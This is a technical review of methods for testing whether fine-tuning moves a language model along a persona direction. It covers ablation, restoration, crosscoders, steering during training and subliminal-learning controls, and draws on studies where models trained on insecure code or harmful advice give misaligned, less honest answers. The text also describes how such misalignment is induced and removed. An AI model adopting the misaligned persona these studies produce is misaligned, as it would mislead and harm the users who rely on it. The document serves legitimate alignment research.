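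Kassem and colleagues also compared their latents with persona vectors for Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice. The misalignment latent had the highest cosines of all 17,920 latents, at only 0.171 and 0.175. The best match in a random dictionary of this size would be about 0.07, so the agreement is stronger than chance, but the latent accounts for only about 3% of each persona vector's squared length. Kassem and colleagues suggest that their latent combines several kinds of misbehaviour that a persona vector separates. Larger dictionaries split such mixtures. With about 114,000 latents instead of roughly 18,000, one or two dominant latents became about six, each linked to a different harmful behaviour. The best single match may depend as much on the size of the dictionary as on the fine-tune, so adding up the contributions of several latents is safer.

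The extra training a crosscoder needs may not be worthwhile for identifying what a model learned. A language model graded the evidence from Delta-Crosscoder, and the scores were similar to the best published scores for the mean activation shift, except on the cat-loving model, where the mean shift scored higher. The comparison is loose because an agent using the mean shift could also question the model. The crosscoder does have the advantage of separating changes that an average combines, such as misalignment and refusal.

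### Cheaper dictionaries

Instead of training a crosscoder, an experimenter can use a sparse autoencoder already trained on the base model. These autoencoders exist for every layer of some Gemma models. Chopra computed the principal components of the activation shift in his four fine-tuned models and searched an autoencoder's 262,144 features for the ones closest to each component.

| Training task | Variance of the shift along the first component, layer 7 | Same, layer 22 |
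|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 78.7% | 32.6% |
| Calling software tools | 74.8% | 17.7% |
| School mathematics | 68.0% | 17.2% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 89.3% | 20.3% |

The shift was concentrated in early layers and spread out in later ones. But Chopra subtracted the mean shift before computing the components, so they describe only how the shift varies from token to token. If fine-tuning added the same steering vector to every token, subtracting the mean would remove it. To test for movement along $v$, the experimenter should look up the mean shift in the dictionary as well as the components.

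The matches were also hard to interpret. In the mathematics model at layer 7, ten features had a cosine above 0.5 in absolute value with the first component. The best random match would be about 0.15, so chance can't explain them. A second language model classed five of the ten as trivia unrelated to any task, and none as reasoning. If the features were perpendicular, their squared cosines with the component would add up to at most 1. They add up to at least 2.5, so the features must overlap heavily. They may all contain a direction along which activations vary a lot, whatever the text. A feature's description is therefore weak evidence about what a shift means. A control fine-tune would show whether the same features match after any training.

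Another option is to train a new dictionary on the activation shifts alone. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) does this for Gemma 2 9B, using LoRA adapters of ranks 4 to 32 trained on general instructions. For each of the 16,384 directions in a new dictionary, the paper finds the closest direction in a dictionary of the base model. The cosine similarity between these pairs averages about 0.071. The paper compares this with an expected value of about 0 for random vectors, and concludes that adapters write in directions that tools built for the base model may miss.

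The baseline for a best match should be the value random vectors would give, which is above zero. For $D = 16{,}384$ directions in $d = 3{,}584$ dimensions, the approximation $\sqrt{2 \ln D / d}$ gives 0.074, and a more exact calculation gives a median of 0.066. Prasanth K reports medians between 0.066 and 0.067, so most of the new directions match the base dictionary about as well as random vectors would. This could mean that adapters use new directions, but it could also mean that many of the dictionary's vectors are mostly noise, for example because they were rarely active in training and stayed close to their random starting values. Comparing two dictionaries trained separately on the base model would settle this, but he acknowledges that he lacks that comparison. His adapters also left the model's answers to test prompts unchanged, so there was no new behaviour for the directions to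 explain.

He also found that the base dictionary reconstructed the shifts worse than a vector of zeros would. That dictionary was built for whole activations, which have much larger norms than the shifts and a different mean, so its failure doesn't show that the shifts point in new directions.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from whole activations. They argue that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of adding new ones. Dictionaries trained on base models reconstructed the activations of base and chat models about equally well, but individual features became active on different inputs, which they call feature drift. In a case study of refusal, they found base-model features that had come to respond to harmful instructions in the chat model, and intervening on those features confirmed that they control refusal.

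Equal reconstruction is limited evidence, because a small new direction would hardly affect the total error. The refusal interventions are more convincing, and the method also addresses the main weakness of crosscoders, which is that each latent has a single activation for both models. A base-model dictionary gives each feature a separate activation in each model, so the experimenter can take the features that make up $v$, run the same text through both models, and see on which inputs the fine-tuned model activates them more. If those increases account for most of the projection $p$, fine-tuning has made the model use the old direction on new inputs. If most of $p$ remains in the reconstruction error, the base dictionary lacks the relevant features, and a crosscoder is worth training.

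## Removing the direction from the fine-tuned model

The cosine, the weight projection and the crosscoder can show that fine-tuning moved a model along $v$, but not that the model's behaviour depends on the movement. To test this, an experimenter removes the direction while the fine-tuned model answers questions, then counts how often the behaviour still appears. The result depends on whether they remove everything along $v$ or only what fine-tuning added.

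### Four kinds of removal

Let $\hat v$ be $v$ rescaled to length 1, so that $\hat v \cdot h$ is the component of an activation $h$ along $v$. Directional ablation subtracts the whole component:

$$h \leftarrow h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) derives this formula as the smallest change to $h$ that removes its component along $v$. Any other change that removes this component would also move $h$ in directions the experimenter wants to leave alone.

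Zero may be an abnormal value, however. If the component is usually between 45 and 55, later layers have never received an activation where it is zero, and the model may misbehave for that reason alone. Setting the component to its mean $\mu$ over some reference text avoids this problem:

$$h \leftarrow h - (\hat v \cdot h - \mu)\,\hat v$$

Restoration gives the fine-tuned model the component that the base model has on the same token:

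$$h_{\text{FT}} \leftarrow h_{\text{FT}} - \left[\hat v \cdot (h_{\text{FT}} - h_{\text{base}})\right]\hat v$$

While the fine-tuned model writes an answer, the base model also has to process each new token, which roughly doubles the compute.

Finally, the experimenter can edit the weights by deleting the part of each writing matrix's update that writes along $v$:

$$\Delta W \leftarrow \Delta W - \hat v \hat v^\top \Delta W$$

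Suppose the component on some token is 4 in the base model and 6 after fine-tuning, and the base model's mean on the reference text is 3. Of the increase, the weight update writes only 0.5 directly, and the other 1.5 comes from old weights whose inputs have changed.

| Method | Component afterwards | Amount removed |
|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | 0 | 6 |
| Setting to the mean | 3 | 3 |
| Restoration | 4 | 2 |
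| Deleting the writes in $\Delta W$ | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Only restoration removes exactly the change that fine-tuning made. Directional ablation removes 6 units, 4 of which were there before fine-tuning. It would remove those 4 even if fine-tuning had not moved the model along $v$.

The top-up case from the first section shows how ablation can mislead. Fine-tuning left the component along $v$ at 1, but ablation lowered the score from 3 to 2 and stopped the behaviour. Restoration would have left both the component and the behaviour unchanged, correctly indicating that a change along $v$ did not cause the behaviour.

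Directional ablation is nevertheless the usual choice. Nadaf traces it to Arditi and colleagues, who in 2024 stopped models from refusing by removing one direction and made them refuse by adding it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists setting a component to its mean as another established form of ablation, alongside zeroing and projection. Minder and colleagues used restoration to study topic bias.

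Nadaf deleted the persona component from the weight updates of three published misaligned models, and misalignment did not fall. The deletion removed only a small part of each update, no more than deleting a random slice of the same size would have. This is weak evidence about whether the behaviour depends on $v$, since most of the movement along $v$ may not come from the deleted component.

He also tried a more drastic edit, removing the persona subspace from everything the writing matrices produce, not just from the update. When he steered along the subspace, the edited model began to prefer misaligned answers at the same strength as the unedited model. When he extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace he had tried to remove. A weight edit therefore needs a follow-up measurement of $\hat v \cdot h$ to check that the component has gone.

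### Controls for an ablation

Removing any direction disturbs a model, so the effect of removing $v$ needs to be compared with the effect of removing another direction. A random direction is often too weak a control, because removing it changes the activations much less. For example, an activation of length 100 in a stream of width 5,120 typically has a component of only 1.4 along a random direction. If its component along $v$ is 6, removing $v$ changes the activation about four times as much.

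An experimenter can match the size of the change by subtracting the same amount along a random direction $u$, so that $h$ becomes $h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,u$. This may not match the effect, because many random directions have little effect on later layers. Minder and colleagues avoided random vectors for this reason. They ran the base model on chat text, picked two token positions at random, and used the difference between the activations at those positions as the control direction. Both activations came from the model's own computation, so their difference probably lies among directions that the model uses. A stricter option is to choose controls that raise the loss on ordinary text as much as ablating $v$ does.

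Nadaf acknowledges this weakness in his controls. His random subspaces have the same rank as the persona subspace and he removed them at the same layers, but they contain a much smaller share of each activation. His comparison therefore can't fully separate the effect of removing the persona subspace from the effect of removing any subspace that the model uses heavily.

Another control is to run the same ablation in the base model. Suppose the base model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the fine-tuned model refuses 99%. If ablating $v$ lowers both to 5%, refusal depended on $v$ both before and after fine-tuning, so the drop doesn't explain the rise from 90% to 99%. In studies of emergent misalignment, the base model gives almost no misaligned answers, so ablation can't measurably reduce them. The experimenter can still check whether ablation makes the base model's answers more cautious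 or less coherent.

Removing a direction for another behaviour tests whether the effect is specific to $v$. If the two directions overlap, the experimenter can subtract the overlap from $v$ and repeat the test. Nadaf's persona subspace overlapped with a direction for the model's usual assistant character (average cosine 0.565), so removing the subspace during training might have worked by weakening that character in general. He repeated the run after taking the overlap out of the subspace, and the model still gave no misaligned answers.

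Coherence and capability scores are also necessary, because an ablation can reduce misaligned answers just by making the model write nonsense. Drake and Eberstadt report misaligned answers as a share of all answers, so an ablation that made half the answers incoherent could halve that share without making the model any better aligned. Also reporting the share among coherent answers shows when this has happened.

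### Ablation in misaligned models

In the running example, Drake and Eberstadt ablated the persona direction in the instruct checkpoint after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They took the direction from that model's own answers and sampled 800 answers per condition.

| Ablation | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 21.4% |
| Own persona direction, best layer band | 9.8% |
| Own persona direction, all layers | 3.1% |
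| Random direction | About 22% |

Ablating the direction that came from insecure code did not reproduce the fall either. The sampling error on each rate is at most about three percentage points, which is too small to explain the fall to 9.8%. But the result comes from one training run, and if Drake and Eberstadt chose the layer band because the fall was largest there, the 9.8% figure somewhat overstates the effect.

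Ablating the direction in the best band left coherence about the same, but ablating it in all layers made the answers less coherent. Incoherence alone would explain the fall to 3.1% only if it had affected about 86% of the answers that would otherwise have been misaligned. It probably explains some of the difference between 9.8% and 3.1%.

Ablating the insecure-code direction may have failed because that direction overlaps little with the medical direction. If two directions have a cosine of $c$, ablating one leaves a fraction $1 - c^2$ of a component along the other. The whitened cosine between the code and medical directions is 0.27. If the raw cosine is similar, ablating the code direction would leave 93% of the component along the medical direction, so behaviour would change little.

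The experiment is good evidence that the medical model's misalignment depends on its persona direction. But Drake and Eberstadt removed the whole component along that direction, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the misalignment depends on the part that fine-tuning added. Restoring the base model's component in the same layer band would show that.

The same test would be feasible on a rank-1 insecure-code LoRA model, which gave 10.4% misaligned answers, or about 83 out of 800. Halving that rate would be a drop of nearly four standard errors. At rank 32, the rate was 3.41%, and halving it would be a drop of only about two standard errors, so the test would need several thousand answers.

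Nadaf ablated his rank-4 persona subspace at three layers of a published Qwen2.5-14B model that fine-tuning on harmful advice had misaligned. The misalignment rate fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a relative reduction of 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%). When he removed a random subspace instead, the rate was 28.2%. The reduction is smaller than Drake and Eberstadt's, but Nadaf's subspace came from the model before fine-tuning, so it could not contain anything training had added.

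He gives two possible reasons why most of the misalignment remained. The fine-tuned model may also produce misalignment in other ways, or ablation at only three layers after training may be too weak. A third possibility is that the subspace, which he built by telling the model that the speaker was reckless or cautious, only partly matches the directions that fine-tuning used. The method can succeed when the behaviour has one simple source, since the same ablation left no misaligned answers among 2,800 in a model whose misalignment came from a single steering direction.

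Herbster and colleagues reduced a model's misalignment by steering it instead of ablating a direction. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then applied an honesty vector from the model before fine-tuning, using two steering methods. Honesty rose to 79.4% and 74.6%, but 24.2% and 20.8% of answers, respectively, were still misaligned. Lost honesty can't be the whole problem, because raising honesty well above its original level removed only about half of the misalignment. Herbster and colleagues infer that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, but the result shows only that the old vector still has a useful component in the new model.

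### Restoring the base model's component

Minder and colleagues applied restoration to the mean activation shift that narrow training causes on all text, which mostly reflects the topic of the training data. They ran the base and fine-tuned models in parallel, replaced the fine-tuned model's component along this shift with the base model's at every token position, and measured the change in loss:

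$$\text{effect} = \text{loss with the base component restored} - \text{loss without intervention}$$

A positive effect means that the change along the direction had helped the model predict the text.

The tests used three small models, each trained on three sets of false facts. Removing the direction made all three clearly worse at predicting the training documents, but it made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary pretraining text. This improvement supports the view that the shift is a form of overfitting. The average effects of removing each of 64 control directions, built from differences between real activations, were close to zero.

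In Gemma 3 1B, the effect on pretraining text was slightly positive, but the control directions had a similar effect. Minder and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had changed this model's activations so much that restoring the base model's component along almost any direction did damage. In general, restoration works best when the two models still use the residual stream in much the same way, and a comparison with control directions shows when they don't.

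Loss is also more sensitive than a count of misaligned answers, because every token contributes to it. Misalignment is rare in the insecure-code models, so an experimenter could measure how restoration changes the loss on prewritten misaligned answers and compare that with the change on aligned answers to the same questions.

### Why a drop does not locate the change

A drop in the behaviour after ablating $v$ shows that the behaviour depends on $v$, but not that fine-tuning moved the model along $v$. As *Causal Abstraction* points out, ablation can reveal whether a model uses a concept but not how the model uses it.

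Suppose an unchanged layer writes along $v$ because fine-tuning changed its input, as in the relay case, and the behaviour now depends on what this layer writes. Ablating $v$ after the layer stops the behaviour. Restoring the component along $v$ to its base-model value also stops it, because fine-tuning changed that component. But none of the weights that fine-tuning changed write along $v$, so deleting the part of $\Delta W$ that writes along $v$ would have no effect. Using restoration and weight deletion together therefore gives more information than either alone. If restoration stops the behaviour and weight deletion does not, the cause lies upstream of the layer.

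The direction may also encode more than the behaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers, and warns that the direction may also encode differences in content or style. If misaligned answers tend to be short and blunt, ablating $v$ could make the model write longer, milder answers, and a judge might score them better for their tone.

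Nadaf measured how large this problem was for his persona subspace. He held the answer's tokens fixed and changed only the description of the speaker, then built a second set of subspaces from contrasts in style, such as formal against casual. The style subspace contained about 18% of the persona subspace, compared with 0.16% for a random one. So most of the persona subspace is distinct from these styles, but the overlap is far above chance. Ablating the style subspace alone would show how much of the drop style can explain.

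### Why the behaviour can survive removal

A behaviour may depend on $v$ even if ablating $v$ doesn't change it. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever its component along either $v$ or a perpendicular direction $w$ is above 3, and fine-tuning has raised both to 5. Ablating $v$ leaves the component along $w$ at 5, so the harmful answers continue. Ablating $w$ alone has no effect either. The harmful answers stop only when both are ablated, which shows that the model depended on them.

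Later layers can also restore $v$. If an experimenter ablates $v$ at layer 20 and layer 25 adds it back, the behaviour may return in the model's output. Measuring $\hat v \cdot h$ at every later layer detects this, and ablating $v$ across several consecutive layers helps prevent it.

Even a small error in the direction can leave much of the component in place. Insecure-code directions from different training seeds have a cosine of about 0.80. If a model moved along its own seed's direction and the experimenter ablated another seed's, 36% of the movement along the model's own direction would remain. If that were still enough to cross the model's threshold for misbehaving, the rate of misbehavior might hardly fall. A direction from the model under test therefore has an advantage for ablation, although it is a poor choice for measuring a cosine. Running the ablation with both that direction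 and one from the base model shows how much the choice matters.

### Adding the direction to another model

The opposite test adds $v$ to a model that doesn't show the behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt took the persona direction from insecure-code models built on the instruct checkpoint and added it to the pretrained checkpoint. The two share their pretraining but none of the later training, so the recipient's own fine-tuning can't explain the result.

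Across the three training seeds with enough misaligned answers to provide a direction, the recipient averaged 2.83% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. In a larger run with the original seed, the rates were 3.55% with the persona direction, 0.90% with a random one and 0.55% with no steering. A sentiment direction gave 0.38%. The misaligned answers appeared on all eight test questions, so one unusual question doesn't explain the increase.

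The effect is small, and about 1.1 of the 2.83 percentage points would have appeared with a random direction. The rest is specific to the persona direction. The test doesn't show whether fine-tuning moved the model far enough along $v$ to matter. Drake and Eberstadt tried several strengths and used one that produced misaligned answers without ruining coherence, but that strength may not match the distance that fine-tuning moved the model.

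Nadaf's results show that the outcome can depend sharply on strength. He added the leading direction of his persona subspace to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which he had not fine-tuned, and expressed the strength as a percentage of the typical activation length.

| Strength | Misaligned, persona direction | Misaligned, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
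| 25% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 45.4% | 0.0% |

At a strength of 30%, the steered model gave more misaligned answers than the fine-tuned model, whose rate was 27.7%. If fine-tuning had moved activations by only 10% of their length along this direction, that movement alone would not explain the fine-tuned model's behaviour. Anyone claiming that movement along $v$ is sufficient should add the amount that fine-tuning added, as well as larger amounts.

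The effect of adding the direction also depends on the model it is added to. When Drake and Eberstadt added the persona direction to the fully fine-tuned insecure-code model, at most 0.25% of its answers were misaligned at any strength. A second test, with strengths recalibrated for each model, again produced misalignment in the pretrained checkpoint but not in two instruction-tuned models. This result is hard to reconcile with their claim that the pretrained checkpoint contains the persona but can't express it coherently. Nadaf's instruction-tuned model responded strongly, so instruction tuning doesn't make models resistant in general.

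Nadaf also ran a version of this test in the weights, fine-tuning the writing matrices on harmful advice but letting them change only along the persona subspace. The model gave 11.5% misaligned answers, compared with 26.7% when the same matrices could change freely. Writing along the subspace was therefore enough to produce some misalignment, although his opposite experiment had shown that training could also produce misalignment without writing there.

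A direction can pass both the removal test and the addition test even if fine-tuning never moved the model along it. The top-up case is an example, since adding $2v$ to its base model also produces the behaviour. The two tests show that $v$ can control the behaviour, but only measuring the change, or restoration, shows whether fine-tuning moved the model along $v$.

### Steering away from the direction during training

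Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model away from $v$ during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training seeds. The increase was between 23 and 27 percentage points in every seed, although pushing away from $v$ seems a natural remedy if movement along $v$ causes the behaviour. Steering along random directions of the same length gave between 15.5% and 19.4% misaligned answers.

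Drake and Eberstadt explain the rise as compensation. Suppose the training data are easiest to fit when the component along $v$ is 6, and the base model's component is 4. Ordinary training adds 2. If the experimenter subtracts 3 throughout training, the weights have to add 5 to reach 6, so the component is 9 once the steering stops.

The same reasoning explains preventive steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes it as adding the unwanted trait during training so that gradient updates don't move the model in that direction. In the example, adding 2 during training provides the whole shift needed to fit the data, so the weights learn nothing along $v$, and the component returns to 4 when the steering stops.

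The rise to 49.7% is good evidence that $v$ influences misaligned answers, but weaker evidence that ordinary medical fine-tuning works through it. Even if the data required no movement along $v$, training might adjust the weights to cancel the subtraction, and the finished model would then behave as if it were being steered towards $v$. Training on good medical advice with the same steering would test this. If misalignment also rose in that model, the steering would be responsible rather than the medical data.

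Compensation also weakens Drake and Eberstadt's conclusion that pushing a model along the direction can't install the behaviour. Their evidence is that, in the 7B model, steering towards the persona during training on insecure code caused no more misalignment than steering along a random direction. But adding $v$ during training leaves the weights with less to learn along it, so this result is what we would expect from preventive steering.

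### Ablating the direction during training

Concept-ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) projects chosen directions out of the activations during training but not afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt report that it reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

Projection sets the component along $v$ to zero whatever the weights are, so the model can't lower the training loss by writing more along $v$ at the ablated layers. Unlike subtracting a fixed vector, it therefore doesn't train the model to compensate with a large component along $v$ that appears when the intervention ends.

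Drake and Eberstadt projected out their persona direction while training a rank-32 LoRA model on insecure code. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they ablated a random direction instead. The model still learned much of the narrow skill, writing insecure code in 8.0% of cases, compared with 10.4% for the control. They ran one seed per condition.

They conclude from these experiments that removing the persona direction works for data whose harm is hidden, such as insecure code, but can increase misalignment for openly harmful data, such as bad medical advice. However, they used projection on the code and subtraction on the medical advice. Nadaf's results suggest that the operation matters more than the type of data. He used projection while training on openly harmful advice, and misaligned answers fell to zero instead of rising. He worked with LoRA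 and a 14B model, so the comparison isn't exact. Projecting out the persona direction during full fine-tuning on the medical data would show whether the operation or the type of data matters more.

Removing a direction after fine-tuning shows whether the finished model relies on it, while training without the direction shows whether the model can learn the behaviour another way. In Nadaf's experiments, projecting out the direction during training prevented all the misalignment, but doing so afterwards removed only about a third.

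Nadaf's projected model also lost the harmful advice it was trained to give, but he scored that task on the same alignment scale as the misalignment, so any intervention that made answers more aligned would have lowered both. This makes it hard to tell whether the projection removed the model's tendency to misbehave or its ability to portray a reckless speaker at all.

A softer approach penalises movement instead of forbidding it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) first compares a base model with a misaligned copy to find sparse-autoencoder latents that changed, and keeps those that can both induce and repair misalignment. It then repeats the fine-tuning with a penalty that applies only when these latents move past their base-model values in the harmful direction. This is close to restoration, since it penalises only the change from the base model and not the base model's own use of the latents.

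Nadaf reports that, despite this penalty, misalignment returned during a second pass over the data, which suggests that the model learned it in a way the penalty didn't block. His own projection worked better, with 0.02% of answers misaligned after two passes, compared with 25.3% without it. Topic bias was harder to prevent. Minder and colleagues tried concept-ablation fine-tuning against it, with only limited effect.

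## Calibrating the tests and reading results that disagree

All of these tests give a number for any pair of models, whether or not fine-tuning moved one of them along $v$. Comparing that number with results for random directions is too lenient. A better comparison is with the same test's results on models for which the experimenter already knows the answer. A positive control is a model that training should have pushed along $v$, and it shows whether the test can detect such a change. A negative control is a model with the same kind of training but without the behaviour, and it shows how large a result training alone can produce.

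### Training a model on a known steering vector

Subliminal learning can provide a positive control. A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can pick up the teacher's traits even when the outputs, such as lists of numbers, are unrelated to those traits. If the teacher is the base model with a steering vector added, the experimenter knows which direction the student should learn.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* describes this experiment, run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 13 vectors. Five came from contrasting prompts for traits such as pirate speech and conciseness, and steering with them clearly changed the model's answers. Two more, for Gen-Z slang and baby talk, produced the trait less than 20% of the time. The other six had no intended meaning. Three were random vectors, and three were random entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The researchers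 did the following for each vector.

1. Add the vector to the base model at one layer, on every prompt token, while the model writes 100,000 number sequences.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on those sequences without the vector, using rank-8 LoRA on all linear layers and three training seeds.
3. Measure the student's mean activation shift at checkpoints during training and compare it with the vector.

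The score for this comparison, empirical activation similarity, is the cosine between $v$ and the mean shift at the marker that opens the model's reply. For steered teachers, the researchers measured the score at the steered layer. For teachers that got their trait from a system prompt such as "You love cats", they averaged it over all layers.

Within 1,000 training steps, the score was above 0.5 for every vector, including the random ones. A random vector has no topic, so a topic shift can't explain its cosine. In a repeat of the experiment with full fine-tuning, the score was above 0.3 for every vector.

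These values show what cosines to expect when a student has learned the vector. The steering vector was the only difference between the teacher and the base model, yet a cosine of 0.5 means that only 25% of the student's squared shift lies along it, and a cosine of 0.3 only 9%. An experimenter who required a cosine near 1 would reject models that had learned the vector. The full fine-tuning result shows that the test can detect movement along a vector after full fine-tuning, at least in a 7B model, so the negative cosine in the running example is unlikely to mean that full fine-tuning hides such movement.

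The researchers trained baseline students on number sequences from an unsteered teacher. In the experiments with system prompts, the corresponding baseline stayed at about 0.1. For a model of this width, 0.1 is six standard deviations above the average for random directions, so comparing it with random directions would have produced a clear detection in a student that had learned no trait.

A high score didn't guarantee a change in behaviour either. The students adopted a trait only if steering with its vector had worked well on the base model. For the weak and random vectors, the students moved along $v$ without acquiring any trait.

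### Checking the layer and the wrong vectors

A positive control can also show whether the test finds the change in the right place. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) steered Gemma 2B at layer 14 and Llama 3.1 8B at layer 21 with vectors for particular animals, then trained LoRA students on 30,000 number sequences from each teacher. Across all layers, the cosine for the cat vector peaked sharply at the layer where they had steered the teacher. If a control peaks several layers away from the steered layer, the experimenter should check for an indexing error before measuring anything else.

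The control should also match its own vector better than it matches others. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that processes images and text, on number sequences from teachers whose system prompts gave them a favourite animal or colour. Each student's mean shift had an average cosine of 0.63 with the change that the system prompt caused in its teacher. But the changes for different teachers had cosines of 0.88 to 0.98 with each other, so the 0.63 shows very little about which trait a student learned.

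To isolate the trait, Amjith and colleagues subtracted the average over the three animals or three colours from each vector. The cosine with the student's own teacher was then 0.31, and the average cosine with the other two was −0.15. The second number adds almost nothing to the first. Once the average is gone, the three teacher vectors $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ add up to zero, so for any student vector $s$,

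$$s \cdot t_2 + s \cdot t_3 = -\,s \cdot t_1$$

If the teacher vectors have similar lengths, a student whose cosine with one of them is 0.31 must have an average cosine of about −0.155 with the others. The evidence is therefore the 0.31 and the fact that every student was closest to its own teacher.

Removal tests need a positive control too, but the published evidence here is weaker. The steered-teacher experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* has no removal test. In the paper's other experiments, restoring the base model's component along the student's own mean shift removed over 50% of the trait in students of prompted teachers, and over 80% when the teacher was fine-tuned to prefer cats. The student's own shift is a favourable direction to test because it contains whatever constant change training made. If restoring it can leave almost half of the trait, a 50%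 drop in another model doesn't show that $v$ plays a minor part.

### Building a positive control for a new study

The positive control should start from the same base model as the fine-tune under test and use the same method, optimiser and amount of training. Number sequences from a different model will probably not work. Sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B that preferred cats raised the preference for cats by 65.7 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B, but changed it by between −3.7 and +0.7 points in four other sizes of Qwen2.5. The optimiser also matters, because student models trained with Adam acquired the preference, while those trained with plain gradient descent did not, even when the training loss was similar.

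Training several students from teachers steered at different strengths shows the weakest steering that the test can distinguish from the negative controls. Without this detection limit, a null result could mean either that fine-tuning did not move the model along the vector or that the test was too insensitive to detect the movement.

However, a student may not move as far as its teacher was steered. Amjith and colleagues found that students moved only 26% of the way along their teacher's direction. To check the distance calculation, the experimenter can skip training and add $\alpha v$ to the base model's activations at one layer. The measured shift at that layer should have a cosine of exactly 1 with $v$ and a projection of $\alpha\lVert v \rVert$ onto it. Glass and colleagues' edited models can be used to check the weight projection in a similar way, because the edit is known exactly.

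Measurements of behaviour need the same treatment. Drake and Eberstadt reproduced Betley and colleagues' insecure-code recipe in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and found that 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned (95% interval 4.3% to 10.1%), which is compatible with the 4.7% that Betley and colleagues reported. Their judge agreed with GPT-4o on 97.8% of 678 answers. The roughly 15 disagreements are few but not negligible when the rates of interest are between 0.1% and 3.4%.

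### What a negative control removes

A negative control rules out only explanations based on what it shares with the fine-tune under test. In an image experiment, Amjith and colleagues measured how far their students' activations on unrelated images moved towards images of the favourite animal or colour. The average movement was 5.44% of the distance between images of the favourite and images of alternatives. In five neutral students, trained on numbers from a teacher without a system prompt, it was −0.08%, so training on number sequences alone can't explain the shift.

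Comparison with the neutral students could not separate the effect of the teacher's preference from that of its topic, because those students had encountered neither. Amjith and colleagues therefore trained students from teachers that hated owls or crimson, or merely thought about them. These students' images moved about as far towards the trait as those of students whose teachers loved owls or crimson. Yet students of the hating teachers named owls as their favourite animal 0% of the time and crimson as their favourite colour 3% of the time, compared with 9% and 65% for students of the loving teachers. The shift reflected the concept, with no detectable information about the preference. An experimenter with only the neutral control could have mistaken it for evidence of a preference.

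In the running example, the secure-code control removes the effects of the prompt format, the training method and learning to write code. It doesn't remove the effect of security flaws as a subject, since they appear only in the insecure data. The security-course version of the insecure code, which Nadaf used in his gradient comparison, would be a stricter control because it contains the same flaws in a harmless setting.

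Weight projections need negative controls for a similar reason. Amjith and colleagues projected each student's weight update onto directions for 12,688 English words. The student's trait came first for 24 of 30 students and was in the top ten for all of them. But some word always comes first, even for a neutral student. To tell whether a student had any trait at all, they compared each word's score $s$ with its scores in ten neutral students:

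$$z = \frac{s - \text{mean over neutral students}}{\text{standard deviation over neutral students}}$$

Each student's detection score was its largest $z$ over all words. At a threshold that detected 90% of the 54 students with a trait, the test flagged none of the neutral students.

### How many control seeds are enough

One control run gives an estimate of the average effect of harmless training, but no information about how much that effect varies. With $n$ control seeds, whose results have mean $\bar p$ and standard deviation $s$, a single new fine-tune is outside the control range if its result is above

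$$\bar p + t_{n-1}\, s \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{n}}$$

or as far below the mean in the other direction. Here $t_{n-1}$ is the usual 5% critical value of Student's $t$ distribution. It is large for small $n$ because a few seeds give a poor estimate of the spread. The formula assumes that control results roughly follow a normal distribution.

Drake and Eberstadt's secure-code LoRA models built on the instruct checkpoint moved 0.4 ± 1.2 units along the persona direction over five seeds. The last column shows the threshold for other numbers of seeds, assuming the same mean and spread.

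| Control seeds | Standard deviations above the mean | Threshold in the running example, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 | 19.1 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The rank-32 insecure-code model moved 8.8 units, which is well above the threshold for five control seeds and also passes with three, but not with two. Three control seeds are therefore the minimum, and five are a sensible default. Going from five to ten lowers the threshold by less than one unit and doubles the compute needed for the controls.

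Detecting smaller effects also takes more seeds for the fine-tune under test. The gap in cosine between insecure and secure code after full fine-tuning almost disappeared over four seeds and had a spread of 0.032. With that spread, detecting a true gap of 0.05 about 80% of the time would take roughly six pairs of runs. Positive controls also vary between seeds. The 65.7-point increase in cat preference comes from six seeds, and the 95% interval for the final rate (49.0% to 86.4%) implies a standard deviation of about 18 points between them.

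### The order of work

The cheap tests should come first, and each can make the next one unnecessary.

1. **Fix $v$ and the thresholds.** Choose the layer, token positions and probe text before looking at the fine-tuned model. If adding $v$ to the base model doesn't produce the behaviour, stop and look for a better vector.
2. **Run the controls.** If the positive control falls inside the range of the negative ones, stop. The test can't answer the question with this vector, layer or text.
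3. **Measure the activation shift.** Look at single prompts as well as the mean. If both stay inside the control range on text that shows the behaviour, the answer is that any movement on such text was below the detection limit. Continue only to look for changes on other inputs or to ask whether the behaviour depends on $v$.
4. **Project the weight update.** This shows whether the trained weights write along $v$ directly and may reveal changes on inputs that the probe text missed.
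5. **Remove the direction.** Restore the base model's component first, then ablate the whole component. If restoration stops the behaviour and control directions don't, the behaviour depends on movement along $v$, and most studies can stop here.
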